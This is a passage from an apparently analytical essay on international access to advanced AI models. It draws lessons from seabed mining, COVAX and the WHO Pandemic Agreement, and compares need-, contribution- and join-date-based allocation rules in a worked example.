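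As in seabed mining, a leading AI state with its own law and companies could abandon a club's order of access whenever it became inconvenient. But a supplier can serve the same AI model to many countries, whereas two companies cannot mine the same nodules. The timescales also differ. The pioneers waited until 2001 for contracts, and nobody has mined commercially yet, so their priority has so far been worth little. Two months' priority for an AI model could lose its value before a treaty body met to discuss a complaint.

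### Vaccines: a shared scheme and separate contracts

The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to give all countries access to Covid vaccines at about the same time. Rich countries could buy doses through it, and donors would pay for poor countries' doses. Every participant would first receive enough for up to 20 per cent of its population, and after that allocation would depend more on need.

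Many rich governments supported COVAX but also signed separate contracts with manufacturers, often before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. By mid-November 2020, buyers had reserved about 7.5 billion doses. Anthony So and Joshua Woo found in the *BMJ* that just over half of these were for high-income countries, which had 14 per cent of the world's people. COVAX had less money early on and ended up behind these buyers in the queue.

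COVAX also depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections rose sharply in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government held back exports to supply its own population. COVAX had planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year, but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. Its contract with the company gave it little protection against the Indian government, and foreign users of American AI models had the same problem with the US government in 2026.

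Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that vaccines would have prevented about 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries in their first year if each country had vaccinated 20 per cent of its people. Separate contracts did not cause all of the shortfall, since some countries also lacked refrigerators, staff or public trust. The contracts also paid for factories before the trials had finished, and without that money everyone might have waited longer. A rule that gave early buyers nothing in return could have left fewer vaccines to share.

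Each government faced a problem similar to the one in the club example. A minister who relied only on COVAX would help strengthen it, but would have to explain to voters why a neighbouring country had vaccines first. A minister who bought vaccines separately could still praise COVAX and use it as insurance. An AI access pool would have the same weakness if its members could also make private deals with the supplier. The members with the most money or the closest ties to Washington would get access first, and the pool would distribute whatever access was left.

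The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, tries to reserve a share of medical products in advance. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their current production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. They would donate at least 10 per cent of production and offer the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a partisan outlet opposed to the agreement. The WHO would distribute the products by public health risk and need, with special attention to developing countries, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026).

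In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. The idea has a precedent. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's network because it expected companies abroad to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a framework under which flu vaccine makers promise part of their output. Withholding the samples worked better than complaining because vaccine makers needed them.

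The new exchange is not yet in force because members have not finished the annex that will set out its details. They missed the first deadline in May 2026. Another round of talks in Geneva ended on 13 November without a final text, and members now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. The agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is complete. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. The 20 per cent means little until the annex defines which manufacturers count as participants.

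An AI agreement could copy the exchange by giving countries early access to models for defending their networks if they promptly reported serious AI incidents or newly discovered software flaws. Even a poor country could qualify, since attackers may try a new method there first. But the annex shows the risk of agreeing on the principle first and leaving the hardest part for later. WHO members postponed that part while the memory of Covid was still fresh, and AI negotiators will have even more reason to do so because nobody knows which model will matter in two years.

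### Need, contribution or date of joining

An access agreement with several members must set the order in which they get access. Suppose a supplier can screen and connect one member every four weeks. Country A pays most of the scheme's costs but has well-protected networks, so it suffers only 1 unit of damage for each week without the model. Country B, which joined first, suffers 2 units a week, and Country C, which is poor and joined last, suffers 5.

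| Rule | Order | A waits | B waits | C waits | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest need first | C, B, A | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 0 | 16 |
| Largest contribution first | A, B, C | 0 | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 48 |
| First to join | B, A, C | 4 weeks | 0 | 8 weeks | 44 |

Giving access in order of need reduces the damage most, but it gives member A little reason to pay. If A left and the supplier could then connect only one member every eight weeks, B would wait eight weeks instead of four and lose 16 instead of 8. Governments would also exaggerate their needs, so someone independent would have to assess them. The neediest applicant may also have the weakest security and so take the longest to screen.

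Ranking members by contribution pays for the scheme and rewards states that accept costs, as the separate vaccine contracts did, but it leaves C waiting longest. Members could contribute careful tests or reports of flaws instead of money. Competition for earlier access would then encourage safety work, provided that someone checked its quality.

Ranking members by when they joined is the easiest rule to verify and can persuade states to join while a club is small, but it also rewards haste. The 1982 resolution combined timing with contribution by requiring 30 million dollars of spending before a cut-off date, which favoured countries that were already rich. In an AI agreement, a similar rule could push governments to sign before they had settled who could revoke access or which security checks applied, which would leave them bound by an agreement with those gaps.

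Real schemes mix allocation rules. The seabed resolution gave pioneers half of each area and reserved the other half for the Enterprise and developing countries. The Pandemic Agreement would distribute up to a fifth of production by need and leave the rest to ordinary contracts. An AI supplier could be more generous, because once a model exists, serving one more ministry requires computing power and screening but no new factory. It could reserve, say, a third of the first places for the most exposed hospitals and power companies in any member state and give the rest to the members that had contributed most. Everyone would have to pass the same security check, including the country that paid for it.
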